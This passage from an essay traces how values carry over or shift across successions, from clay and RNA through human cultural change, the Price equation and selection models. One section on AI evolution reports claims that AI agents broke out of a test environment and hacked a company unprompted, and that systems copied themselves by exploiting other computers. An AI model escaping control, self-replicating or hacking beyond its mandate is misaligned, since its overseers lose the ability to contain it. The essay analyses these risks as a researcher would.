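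The clay stage remains speculative. A later change, from RNA to DNA, has much more support. Many researchers think early life stored its hereditary information in RNA, which cells still use for working copies of genes.

The transition from RNA to DNA and the proposed one from clay to RNA differ in whether anything like values could carry over. RNA and DNA use closely matching alphabets, so a sequence can be copied from one to the other letter by letter, and the stored information could survive. Clay patterns do not translate into RNA, so in Cairns-Smith's hypothesis the new molecules began with patterns of their own and nothing in the clay's record carried over. Moravec borrowed the term "genetic takeover" for his forecast about machines, but he expected human knowledge and goals to survive the change, as genetic sequences could in the step from RNA to DNA.

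A takeover can also happen without invasion or open conflict. If the clay theory is right, organic molecules spread because they helped the clay copy itself, and every step except the last was good for that copying. Someone checking each change against the clay's interests would have found little to object to until it was too late.

### Have humans abandoned what selection "aimed at"?

Genes affect the next generation through what animals do, but they can't direct an animal from moment to moment. So selection favoured brains with drives towards things that had usually led to surviving offspring, such as rich food, sex, status, and the safety of one's children. An ape could not have worked out how best to spread its genes, but as long as conditions stayed roughly the same, wanting sex and status spread them well enough.

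Humans changed the conditions in which their drives evolved. Contraception lets people satisfy their sex drive without having children, and many people who could afford ten children have one or none. Learned practices can also override instincts. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich notes in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) that even learning abilities favoured by natural selection can produce all kinds of maladaptive practices.

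On one reading, humans have stopped pursuing what natural selection shaped them to pursue. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, Grace sums up the complaint that if we cared about spreading our genes, we would use today's wealth to raise families of fifty children. AI researchers often tell this story to warn that a process that keeps whatever performs well may produce something that performs well only under test conditions.

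The AI writer Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks evolution did align humans with reproduction. He estimates that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than four orders of magnitude, which roughly fits populations of about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If becoming clever commonly stopped animals from reproducing, Cannell says, we should expect to find the ruins of clever species that died out, and we don't. Grace argues more broadly that natural selection favours whatever is good at existing, and notes that humanity, or some important aspects of it, might last a very long time and spread among the stars.

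Critics in the comments on both posts reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if they harm everyone, and doesn't reward total numbers or existence. One commenter on Cannell's post imagines a gene that gives its carriers a slight reproductive advantage while lowering everybody's reproduction. Suppose carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the average falls from 2.2 surviving children per couple when nobody has the gene to 1.8 when everybody does. The gene will still spread to the whole population, which will then shrink by a tenth in every generation. Cannell answers that local groups and whole species also multiply or die out, so selection at those levels counteracts such genes.

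The critics explain the mechanism better, because selection within a population is usually much faster than selection between species. Cannell is right about the tally so far, but the missing ruins he cites are weak evidence, because we know of only one species that has ever developed advanced technology, and the contraceptive pill has existed for less than three generations. Selection had no aim, so neither tally records what it "really" aimed at. One commenter on Grace's post says that the history of selection fits either description, and that nothing settles which one correctly extends to new cases.

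On either reading, hardly anyone values copies of their genes as an end in itself. Humans are numerous because they want other things that have so far led to children. Their case counts against both the hope that a successor will take up its predecessor's purposes and the expectation that a mismatch in purposes will quickly end in disaster.

A species can also succeed by count without its members living good lives. Another commenter on Cannell's post suggests measuring success by a population's total body mass, and points out that cattle then do better than humans because we breed them for food.

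The gap between wants and fitness might also narrow. Suppose a tenth of a population raises three children per couple, everyone else raises 1.6, and all children grow up to have as many children as their parents did. The larger families' descendants would make up about 58% of the population after four generations, or roughly a century. But children often don't follow their parents in this, and those from large families may adopt their neighbours' habits. How far they do depends on both genes and how values pass between people.

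### Mammals after the dinosaurs

Mammals did not descend from the dinosaurs they replaced. Both groups appeared more than 200 million years ago, and mammals were small for most of their overlap. After the asteroid strike, mammals came to fill the dinosaurs' roles as large plant-eaters and large hunters.

The palaeontologist Michael Benton has argued since the 1980s that competition explains fewer replacements of one dominant group by another than people assume. If one group drives out another, fossils should show the first growing as the second shrinks, in the same places and over the same period. If newcomers fill a vacancy, the older group should disappear before the newcomers expand. The fossil record of large mammals fits the vacancy pattern much better, which suggests that mammals were not already displacing the dinosaurs. Benton also thinks that the dinosaurs rose partly through vacancy,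 after other large plant-eating reptiles had died out. A 2016 analysis by Manabu Sakamoto, Benton and Chris Venditti found that dinosaurs had been losing species faster than they formed new ones long before the asteroid. Other researchers dispute this, and it wouldn't show that mammals caused the decline.

Mammals took over ecological roles that dinosaurs had held, but nothing suggests that they inherited the dinosaurs' drives. Both groups hungered, fled and mated, and some dinosaurs sat on their eggs. But these similarities came from a common ancestor more than 300 million years ago, or from facing similar problems, and would have existed even if the two groups had never met. The distinctive traits of mammals also long predated their dominance. All living mammals make milk, so their common ancestor almost certainly did too, and mothers were feeding their young this way while dinosaurs were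 still the dominant large land animals. To learn what the next dominant animals would care about, an observer in the late dinosaur age would have had to study the small mammals.

Because mammals took over niches that the large dinosaurs had left vacant, their success is weak evidence that they were superior. They had to survive the disaster that killed the large dinosaurs, but they didn't have to outcompete them while they were alive.

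### A transition with humans among the parts?

Several evolutionary biologists have recently asked whether another transition might be under way. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the two together. Some biologists think humans have already gone through a similar transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue on the question, describes one proposal in which a closed human group and its culture became a kind of early organism at least half a million years ago. It calls this line of enquiry speculative, since people inside such an organism would find it hard to recognise.

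A person and an AI system would have to meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit. Dependence alone would not be enough, because a person who relies on an AI system all day does not reproduce jointly with it. Rainey considers three possibilities. AI systems that never reproduce could still change which people have children, but this would only alter selection on humans. AI systems that copied themselves and evolved could enter a partnership with people, as the two microbes did. Or society could arrange for each child to receive an AI system derived from those of its parents, so that families passed on the pair. Rainey regards the last as the clearest candidate. He also suggests that a company could come to reproduce if an AI system held its routines and someone copied that system to start new companies.

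The inheritance here looks fragile. For selection to act on families and their AI systems together, the combination of a child and her AI system must resemble her parents' combination more than other people's. But developers now replace their AI models within months, much faster than human generations pass. By the time a child had children of her own, her system might have much more in common with her neighbours' systems than with her parents'. Rainey's proposal could still work if families handed down stored information and settings instead of the model itself, but somebody would have to keep those compatible with newer models for generations.

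His warning about control is better supported. In the merger that made complex cells, one partner came to regulate the other, and nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result. Humans might become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having made the AI would not protect them, because once selection acts on the whole, "the provenance of the parts becomes evolutionarily irrelevant". According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, Rainey and Hochberg also think it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

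Szathmáry now worries about replacement as well as merger. With the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, he warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release on their paper, gives their reasoning. Any imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farm animals became more docile over thousands of years because breeders could select for meat, milk or wool without making the animals better at escaping. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system escape. Escape doesn't require great intelligence, though, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any.

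Boudry thinks the danger is further off. He classes today's AI systems as domesticated because developers decide which ones to copy. He sees no loop that makes a system's spread depend on whether it deceives anyone, and without one, he argues, it has no interests in the sense that a moth does. He also says that these systems would do nothing if left unprompted. A commenter on his post objects that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to systems that have copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this behaviour did not evolve, but say that it could allow evolution outside human control to begin.

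The break-in is evidence against the view that machines wait passively for instructions. It does not show that any AI lineage has interests, because interests would require a history of selection among its copies. The two sides disagree less about policy than they seem to, since Boudry accepts that self-replicating AI in the wild could do great harm and supports a ban on releasing it.

The comparison with past transitions is also weaker for values than for control. People can notice a loss of autonomy, dislike it and try to prevent it, whereas the microbes that merged could not object. A new evolutionary individual also would not need a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI composite could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still lack the further organisation needed to be a single thinking individual.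 Such a composite could have interests, as the moth does, but no values of its own, while selection slowly changed what the people in it want.

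## How far have human values moved since foraging?

The way people live has changed enough to alter what they want, and recently enough to leave evidence. Until about 12,000 years ago, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming then spread over most of the world, and in the last 250 years coal, oil and gas have changed life again. Only about 480 generations have passed in those 12,000 years, compared with roughly 200,000 since humans' small-brained ancestors, so most of the change in values since then was probably cultural rather than genetic.

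### Morris's three stages

In 1982 some archaeology students in the Greek village of Assiros watched an old man ride past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. They asked him why she wasn't riding. He answered that she didn't have a donkey. One of the students, Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, later built a theory to explain both the answer and his own surprise at it. (He admits that the old man may have been joking.)

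Morris argues that the way a society captures energy limits how it can organise itself, and that each form of organisation rewards some values and penalises others. Foragers move often, own little and can walk away from anyone who tries to boss them around, so hierarchy is hard to sustain. Farmers need irrigation, roads and defence, and societies that provided these from the top down generally beat those that didn't. Factories and markets do best when people can move freely between roles and have money to spend, which favours societies that stop sorting people by birth or sex.

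He limits the comparison to hierarchy and violence. He suspects that other values would show similar patterns, and says that critics could refute him by finding that they don't. His ratings describe how a typical society of each kind regards four things:

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Wealth inequality | Bad | Good | Middling |
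| Gender inequality | Middling | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Middling | Middling to bad | Bad |

On hierarchy, modern people are closer to foragers than either are to farmers. Tolerance of violence has fallen at each step.

The evidence is much better for some stages than for others. For fossil-fuel societies, Morris can use opinion polls. In one, 81% of people thought gender equality was important, including 98% in Britain and 60% in India. For farming societies, he has the writings of a literate few, archaeology, and reports by twentieth-century anthropologists, who regularly found that villagers considered respect for authority part of being a good person. For foragers, he has bones, tools, and accounts of the groups that survived long enough for anthropologists to live with them. When asked about chiefs, one !Kung man in southern Africa replied that of course they had headmen, since each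 of them was headman over himself. But such groups had met farmers and industrial societies, and this contact may have changed their values, according to an IEET website discussion of Morris's book.

Morris estimates that very roughly one in ten foragers died by violence, compared with one in twenty farmers and fewer than one in a hundred people today. Anthropologists could easily miss violence at the forager rate, because a band of a dozen people would have only about one killing every 25 years, and few anthropologists stay for even two years. These rates are only indirect evidence about values, because people can hate violence and still live amid a lot of it.

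In an interview, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris says that foragers and farmers both believed in fairness. Foragers took it to mean treating everybody the same, while farmers thought people were plainly different and should be treated differently, which allowed Aristotle to conclude that some were natural slaves. Foragers and farmers therefore shared a general value but disagreed completely about what it required.

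Morris claims strong correlations between energy and values, but grants that the causal explanation is still open to argument. Part of the explanation may be that societies with some values grow faster than others. If the advantage were 0.1% a year and nobody ever changed their mind, a value would take about 9,200 years to spread from 1% of the world's population to 99%, which is roughly how long farming dominated. To spread as far in the two centuries since industrialisation, it would need an advantage of about 4.6% a year, far more than differences in population growth could sustain. Differences in growth might therefore explain much of the change from foraging to farming, but the industrial change must have come mostly from people adopting new values or teaching them to their children. Morris's account allows for this, since he says that flows of energy alter what people gain or lose by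 each decision, without changing anyone's moral character.

Morris's critics mostly complain that three categories of society are too few. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, points out that Morris leaves out pastoralists, the herding peoples whose warriors became the ruling class of farming societies in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia, so the rulers of a farming society could value rank and violence much more than the villagers did. Classical Athens, which the classicist Richard Seaford raises in a reply to Morris, also fits the scheme poorly, since its male citizens governed themselves. Morris treats such trading cities as exceptions that support his theory, because trade gave them extra energy. Ranalli thinks that a commercial society rewards initiative, free thinking and accountable law however much energy it captures. If he is right, social organisation shapes values,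 and energy matters mainly through its effect on organisation.

Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, disputes the lesson Morris draws from a research trip to Kenya. Morris was determined not to behave like a colonial anthropologist with a staff of underpaid locals, but he found that he couldn't fend for himself and hired local women to fetch water and cook. He takes this as a case of his values adapting to a farming society. But Kenya is part of the industrial world economy, and Pitetti replies that Morris had depended on the labour of poor foreigners in England too, where he couldn't see them. On this view, people in rich countries may have moved less far from farmers' tolerance of hierarchy than their answers to pollsters suggest.

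### Korsgaard's reply

Morris's motto is that "each age gets the thought it needs", and he infers that philosophers who look for one best system of values are probably wasting their time. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), a chapter in the same book, distinguishes the values people accept, which she calls positive values, from the values they ought to accept, which she calls real moral values. Most farming societies approved of slavery, but this is a fact about their positive values. It doesn't show whether slavery was acceptable, just as the old belief that the Sun circled the Earth didn't show whether it did. According to The Humanist's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a review of the book, Korsgaard faults Morris for inferring that real values don't exist, and argues that moral progress is real.

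Korsgaard also suggests a different history, in which ideologies began to distort everyone's moral judgement once farming allowed a few people to amass property and power, and science and widespread literacy are now helping people to overcome it. Morris doesn't believe this. He replies that farmers were as shrewd as anybody else and that no elite could have fooled them for ten thousand years.

Neither of them has much testimony from the people at the bottom. Even in Athens, perhaps one person in ten could read, and a slave had good reason to tell his master that he accepted his place whether or not he did. Rebels in farming societies usually wanted a better king and hardly ever wanted to abolish kingship, which supports Morris. Against this, Ranalli notes that resistance to domination keeps recurring, from foragers ridiculing an arrogant young hunter to peasant wars and egalitarian religions.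 The less deeply farmers accepted hierarchy, the less their values differed from those of foragers.

### The plough

Differences in how people farmed allow a sharper test of whether work shapes values. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that the plough had made women less important in the fields. Someone with a hoe or digging stick can farm without great strength and with small children nearby. Guiding a plough and controlling the animal that pulls it takes strong arms and shoulders, and ploughing reduces the weeding, which women and children often did. So men took over the fields while women worked at home, and people came to think this arrangement proper.

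Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They used records of whether more than a thousand pre-industrial societies had the plough, and matched those societies to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population descends from plough users. They then compared countries, controlling for present income and for other features of the ancestral societies, including how well the land suited farming, whether the climate was tropical, whether people had large domestic animals, and how complex their settlements and politics were.

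By their estimates, women's labour force participation is roughly 15 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough than in one where nobody's did. That is a large gap, since only about half of women are in the labour force in the average country. People with plough-using ancestors are also more likely to agree that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders.

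Societies that already favoured men may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and his colleagues compared land suited to different crops. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and soil and climate determine which of them grows best, regardless of attitudes towards women. Land suited to the plough crops also predicts less equal gender roles today. A similar pattern appears among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who share laws and labour markets with their neighbours but have different ancestors. The study rules out the simplest alternative explanations, but wheat-growing regions may still have differed from millet-growing ones in some other way that affected gender roles.

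The results support Morris's general idea but fit badly with his motto that each age gets the thought it needs. Hoe farmers and plough farmers belong to the same stage in his scheme, yet they came to differ on gender, one of his four topics. Most of their descendants have never used a plough, and the attitudes that ploughing encouraged are of little use in their economies. Their ancestry still predicts what they think about women and jobs, which it would not do if values depended only on present needs.

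### What people everywhere approve of

Morris picked topics on which societies differ. Ranalli says this choice exaggerates the breaks between eras, and that security and autonomy, which Morris doesn't examine, would show more continuity. Foragers often had a fair degree of both, while farmers gave up some autonomy for a safe harvest and a lord's protection.

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for continuity in human values in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). Their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation predicts that people will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. They searched ethnographies of 60 societies from around the world for passages in which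 people judged any of these good or bad, and found 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it took daring, placing bravery above respect for others' possessions.

If one judgement in twenty were negative, the search should have found about 48 negative ones, so open disapproval of these behaviours is probably rare. But nobody can now question the villagers, and many of the ethnographies are old. Their writers may have recorded as "moral" whatever looked moral to a visiting European or American. The fair division of disputed goods appeared in only a minority of the societies, which could mean that the others lacked the norm or that no visitor asked about it. In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to search texts on 256 societies and again found the seven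 themes to be widespread. This larger sample draws on the same kind of archive, so it has the same weakness.

Even if the finding is entirely correct, very different societies could fit it, because the study measured only whether people approve of the seven behaviours, not how they rank them or whom they apply them to. The list includes both deference to superiors and fair division, so a pharaoh's subject and a !Kung hunter could approve of all seven but disagree about which matters most. They could also disagree about who belongs to the group, and people who admire bravery and loyalty may show both by massacring a neighbouring village.

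### Have nations grown apart?

*Worldwide Divergence of Values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) compared 76 national cultures up to 2022, using the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to people in many countries since 1981. It found that their values had diverged, whereas countries should become more alike as they industrialise if industrial life pushes every society towards the same values. Values diverged most on questions of tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality is ever justifiable and whether children should learn obedience, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

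They also found that countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout, as Morris would expect. But over time, being neighbours became a better predictor of similar values, as values converged within regions while diverging worldwide.

The gap between two countries' values can widen even when both move in the same direction. Suppose approval of divorce rises from 20% to 70% in one country and from 10% to 20% in another. Both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 50. Morris could therefore say that late industrialisers are further back on the same path. Forty years of surveys can't refute that, but the growing influence of geography counts against it, because a country's position on a shared path shouldn't depend increasingly on its neighbours.

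### Did technology come first?

In Morris's account, values follow from how people make a living. The researcher Ben Garfinkel takes a similar view of the first farmers. He thinks their values changed largely as a result of the new technology and economy, and that the Neolithic revolution, the change from foraging to farming, did not happen because people became less egalitarian, fonder of slavery or more attached to staying in one place. The average society of 1000 AD was very different from that of 10,000 BC. Garfinkel's intuition is that the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change, though nobody has measured this.

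One reader offered vegetarianism as a counterexample to Garfinkel's claim. Southern China and India have fairly similar climates and crops, but for centuries far more Indians than Chinese have avoided meat. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39% of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian. This difference is important because factory farming may be among the largest sources of suffering that humans cause. Garfinkel accepted the example and added the division between Christian Europe and the Muslim Middle East, which has lasted more than a thousand years. But his claim is about the average society over many millennia, and differences like these can persist without changing the average much.

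The example is stronger evidence against the idea that a successor's values could be inferred from its technology, because two peoples who made their living in similar ways came to hold opposite views about whether animals are food. Ranalli adds that values sometimes speed up technological change. He thinks the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment hastened the industrial conditions in which egalitarian values later did well. If so, technology and values influenced each other during industrialization, even if the influence in the Neolithic ran mostly from technology to values.

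### Hanson on the return of the forager

In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, a prepublication review of Morris's book, Robin Hanson treats the farming era as the exception. He thinks forager attitudes come more naturally to humans because our ancestors evolved as foragers. Farmers had to act against their inclinations by staying put, obeying, marrying for life and working long, dull days. Religion, shame and the fear of hunger kept them doing so. As societies become rich, that fear weakens and people drift back towards leisure, travel, looser sexual rules, less religion and more equality.

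Morris and Hanson agree about the pattern but disagree about its cause. Morris argues that modern equality spread because it helps societies compete, while Hanson sees it as more like a luxury that wealth makes possible and worries that much of present culture is maladaptive. Future competition would therefore preserve equality if Morris is right, but might erode it if Hanson is.

Some of the evidence fits Hanson's account poorly. Rich societies have not returned to the foragers' tolerance of violence. Their members also accept more ranking and supervision at work than most foragers would have, which Hanson himself treats as an exception. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf became very rich without becoming politically egalitarian, which is hard to explain if wealth alone loosens hierarchy. Morris can explain them more easily, because a state funded by oil doesn't need a large class of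 educated and prosperous citizens. The genetic half of Hanson's account is also open to doubt. Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argued in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009) that farming also changed human genes, in favour of planning and docility. That claim is controversial, but if it is even partly true, farmers' descendants have less of a forager nature to return to.

### What would a forager think of us?

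By the content test, a forager from 12,000 years ago who spent a few years in a modern city with an interpreter would find much that was familiar. People love their children, share meals, tell stories, return favours and make fun of the self-important. Other aims would be new to her, such as a career, a pension or a personal best in the marathon. Some of her own would be missing, perhaps including a duty to share meat with whoever asks, or a bond with the spirits of a particular valley.

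She would probably pass the understanding test too, though the stock market might take most of a year to explain. In the twentieth century, many foragers learned to deal with wages, schools and courts within a lifetime, and anthropologists learned to understand foragers' reasons for what they did.

The rating test is harder, because she might dislike a great deal. She would see people taking orders all day from someone no better than themselves, and hoarding more than they could use while others slept in doorways. She might find sheds full of caged hens worse than either. But she would see that nearly all children survive to adulthood. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation*, estimate that close to half of children in past societies died before adulthood, foragers included. The figure today is about one in twenty-five.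 A woman who had buried two or three of her own children would be unlikely to call such a world nearly worthless.

In a 1753 letter, Benjamin Franklin remarked that Native American children raised by colonists would go back to their relatives after visiting them once, and that colonists who had lived as captives among Native Americans often returned to them after being ransomed. This is loose evidence about foragers, because most of those Native peoples farmed as well as hunted, and the captives often had adoptive families to go back to. It does suggest that people who knew both ways of life could strongly prefer one, and that they didn't always prefer the society that was taking over.

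By these tests, modern values differ from those of foragers, who would find some of them repugnant, but they are not alien in the strict sense. A forager who cared only about his own people and their hunting grounds might disagree, since in many places farmers took the land and the foragers disappeared. But he would be objecting to the dispossession, and he could object equally if the land had been taken by another band of foragers who shared all his values.

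## What makes values change from one generation to the next?

Approval of hierarchy could have become common among early farmers in two ways. People who approved of it may have raised or taught more of the next generation than people who didn't. Or everyone may have had about the same influence, but learners came to approve of hierarchy a little more than their teachers had. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates these two kinds of change.

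### The Price equation

For one generation of change, the equation is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is a number for how strongly one member of the older generation holds a value, such as approval of hierarchy on a scale from 0 to 10.
- z̄ is the average of z over the older generation, and Δz̄ is the younger generation's average minus the older one's.
- w is a person's fitness, which for culture means the number of people in the younger generation who learn from her. w̄ is the average of w.
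- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w times z, minus the product of their two averages. It is positive if people who hold the value more strongly tend to have more learners.
- Δz, without the bar, is the average score of one person's learners minus her own score. E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz over the older generation, so teachers with many learners count for more.

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and E(w Δz) is the part that happens during transmission.

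Suppose the older generation consists of Ann, who scores 4 and has one learner, and Bess, who scores 8 and has three. The average score is 6 and the average number of learners is 2. The average of w times z is 14, so the covariance is 14 − 12 = 2. If all four learners copy their teachers exactly, the transmission term is zero and the average score rises by 2/2 = 1 point, to 7. But if each learner scores 1.5 points lower than her teacher, the transmission term is −3. The two terms then add up to −1, and dividing by 2 gives a fall of half a point, to 5.5, so average approval of hierarchy declines even though Bess, who approves of it more, had more learners.

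The Price equation does not make forecasts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it is an identity, true because of how its terms are defined. (He measures fitness relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and drops out.) Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation likewise gives a general definition of selection.

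For genes, the transmission term is usually close to zero, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever a gene does. Lasting change in one direction is therefore good evidence of selection. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that culture is different, because people forget, simplify and adapt what they learn, often in consistent directions. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, and the three graphs look almost identical. In the first version, singers of simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, learners preferred virtuosos with complicated songs, but lost so much of the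 complexity that songs became simpler anyway.

Real people also change what they pass on. In one kind of experiment, a person hears a story and retells it to the next person, and so on down a chain. Each person passes the story to only one other, so there can be no selection, yet the stories change a lot and in systematic ways. So a historian who knows only that approval of slavery fell can't tell whether its opponents had more influence or whether each generation found slavery a little harder to accept than the last.

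### Errors, revision, conformity and prestige

When copying errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, the transmission term stays near zero, but the errors still supply some of the differences that selection acts on. Errors that consistently lean one way, such as a tendency to remember a religion's rules and forget the exceptions, can move the average even without selection.

Deliberate revision also belongs in the transmission term. A woman raised to think that girls should obey their brothers may decide otherwise and teach her children the new view. Researchers call this guided variation. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) point out in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about* that, unlike selection, it works even where people don't differ. A population in which everyone holds the same value can abandon it if everyone's thinking leads the same way.

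Conformity and prestige work through the covariance term because they affect whom people copy, not how a value changes when it is copied. Conformists adopt the majority's choice at a rate higher than the majority's share. Vallinder gives the example of a shopper who finds that three out of five websites recommend the same headphones. She is a conformist if, given that level of support, she would buy them more than 60% of the time. Conformity can favour any value that is already common, so it keeps groups different from one another and makes it hard for a new value to start spreading. Prestige can spread values that have nothing to do with success, because people who admire a great hunter may also copy his opinions about marriage.

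Chance affects the covariance too. If the three most popular teachers in a small village happen to be pacifists, pacifism will spread there even if it did nothing to make them popular. This is random drift, and it matters most in small populations. Gardner removes it from the selection term by using each individual's expected fitness instead of its actual fitness.

Values can also persist without faithful copying. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly reconstruct traditions. Few people tell *Cinderella* in the same words, but the wicked stepmother recurs, perhaps because human minds find her especially memorable. Love of one's children or resentment of bullies may persist in a similar way. If so, these values depend on the kind of mind that reconstructs them, and a successor with a different kind of mind could inherit all of human tradition and reconstruct different values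 from it.

Nettle doubts that the equation fits many changes in moral and political views, because it requires influence to run only from an older generation to a younger one. In an argument between friends, each may change the other's mind several times, and neither is simply the ancestor of the view they end up with. The distinction between the two terms is still useful in such cases, but the terms may have no definite numerical values.

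### How long selection takes

A small advantage can eventually make a rare value common. Suppose people with a certain value make up 0.1% of a population, and the ratio of their numbers to everyone else's grows by 1% per generation. The ratio must grow from 1:999 to 1:1 for them to become half the population, which takes ln(999)/ln(1.01), or about 694 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 17,000 years, longer than people have been farming. At one generation per day, which might be possible among uploads competing for work, it is less than two years.

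Hardly anyone would notice the type for a long time, because it needs about 231 generations, or nearly 6,000 years for humans, to reach even 1%. If it starts with a single bearer, it will probably disappear before then. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new gene with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of not being lost through bad luck.

Cultural traits can spread much faster, because people can convert. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that the number of Christians grew by about 40% a decade, from 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350. Vallinder reports some of Stark's reasons: Christians cared for one another during two great plagues, didn't kill infant daughters, and had more children than other Romans. But a group growing at that rate more than doubles every 25 years. Births alone couldn't plausibly achieve that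 under ancient death rates, so much of the growth must have come from conversion.

Stark's growth rate depends on rough guesses about the number of Christians at the start and end of the period. If there were 10,000 Christians in AD 40 instead of 1,000, growth of only 30% a decade would have produced the same total. Growth at Stark's rate also could not have continued, because two more decades of it would have produced about 66 million Christians in an empire of perhaps 60 million people.

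### Random walks, with and without a pull

Values might also change without being pushed in any consistent direction. In the simplest model, an unconstrained random walk, a population's values are a point in a space with one dimension for each value. Each generation, the point moves a fixed distance in a random direction. Because these moves partly cancel out, the expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time, so it takes four times as long to get about twice as far. The distance has no upper limit. In a space of three or more dimensions, the point will probably never return to where it started.

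In the other model, something pulls the population back towards an optimum. Suppose each generation closes 1% of its distance from the optimum before taking its random step. The pull is stronger at greater distances, and eventually it balances the effect of the random steps. The expected squared distance then levels off at about 50, a typical distance of about 7 steps. The table compares the two models for a population that starts at the optimum.

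| Generations | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with a 1% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 steps | 3.0 steps |
| 480 (since the first farmers) | 22 steps | 7.1 steps |
| 200,000 (since humans' small-brained ancestors) | 447 steps | 7.1 steps |

The models with and without a pull towards a fixed optimum give nearly the same result over ten generations, so a few decades of opinion surveys can't show which is closer to the truth. Over the long run, a predecessor should expect its successors to move ever further from its values if there is no pull, whereas a pull should keep even very distant successors within a limited range.

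However, that range lies around the optimum, and the predecessor's values may not be there. If the optimum moves, as Morris thinks it did when farming replaced foraging, values will tend to follow it. Distance in this space also measures only how much the content of the values differs, not how the predecessor would judge them.

### Which preferences does selection favour?

In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull modelled which preferences selection favours. In their model, people meet in pairs and their actions determine how well each reproduces, but nobody can see the other person's preferences. Which preferences selection favours depends on assortative matching, the tendency of like to meet like. They measure this by σ, the chance that someone with a rare type of preference meets another person of the same type. It is 0 if people meet at random, and 1/2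 for siblings who each take their preferences from one parent, picked at random.

Alger and Weibull show that selection favours people who maximise:

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here x is a person's own action, y is her partner's, and π is the reproductive payoff. The first part is what she actually gets. The second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does, which reflects the moral question "What if everyone did that?" The weight κ is her degree of morality, and selection favours a κ equal to σ. A population with these preferences resists any rare type that behaves differently. A selfish population, with κ = 0, can be invaded if σ is above zero and selfish people behave differently from partly moral people.

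Suppose helping takes 1 unit from a person and gives her partner b units. Helping changes the total she maximises by κb − 1, so if κ is 1/4, she will help whenever her partner gains more than four times what she loses. Selection can therefore produce people who are neither complete egoists nor saints, and a change in who meets whom can change how moral selection makes them. The result would be different if people could see one another's preferences, since someone who is visibly vengeful may deter cheats.

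Alan Rogers studied patience in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). Suppose a mother can use some food herself or invest it for her daughter to use a generation later. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so Rogers argued that selection would leave the mother indifferent between the two if the daughter would gain twice what the mother gives up. Doubling over a 30-year generation is a return of about 2.3% a year, and Rogers predicted a long-term interest rate of roughly 2%. If the required benefit doubles with each generation, a benefit ten generations away would have to be about 1,000 times as large as one today to count equally.

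In 2008, Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes accepted Rogers's basic idea for deriving preferences from fitness, but showed that the 2% figure doesn't follow, because parents and children won't generally settle at the balance of transfers he assumed. So selection may well have shaped people's patience, but this model doesn't show how patient they became.

### Will long views win?

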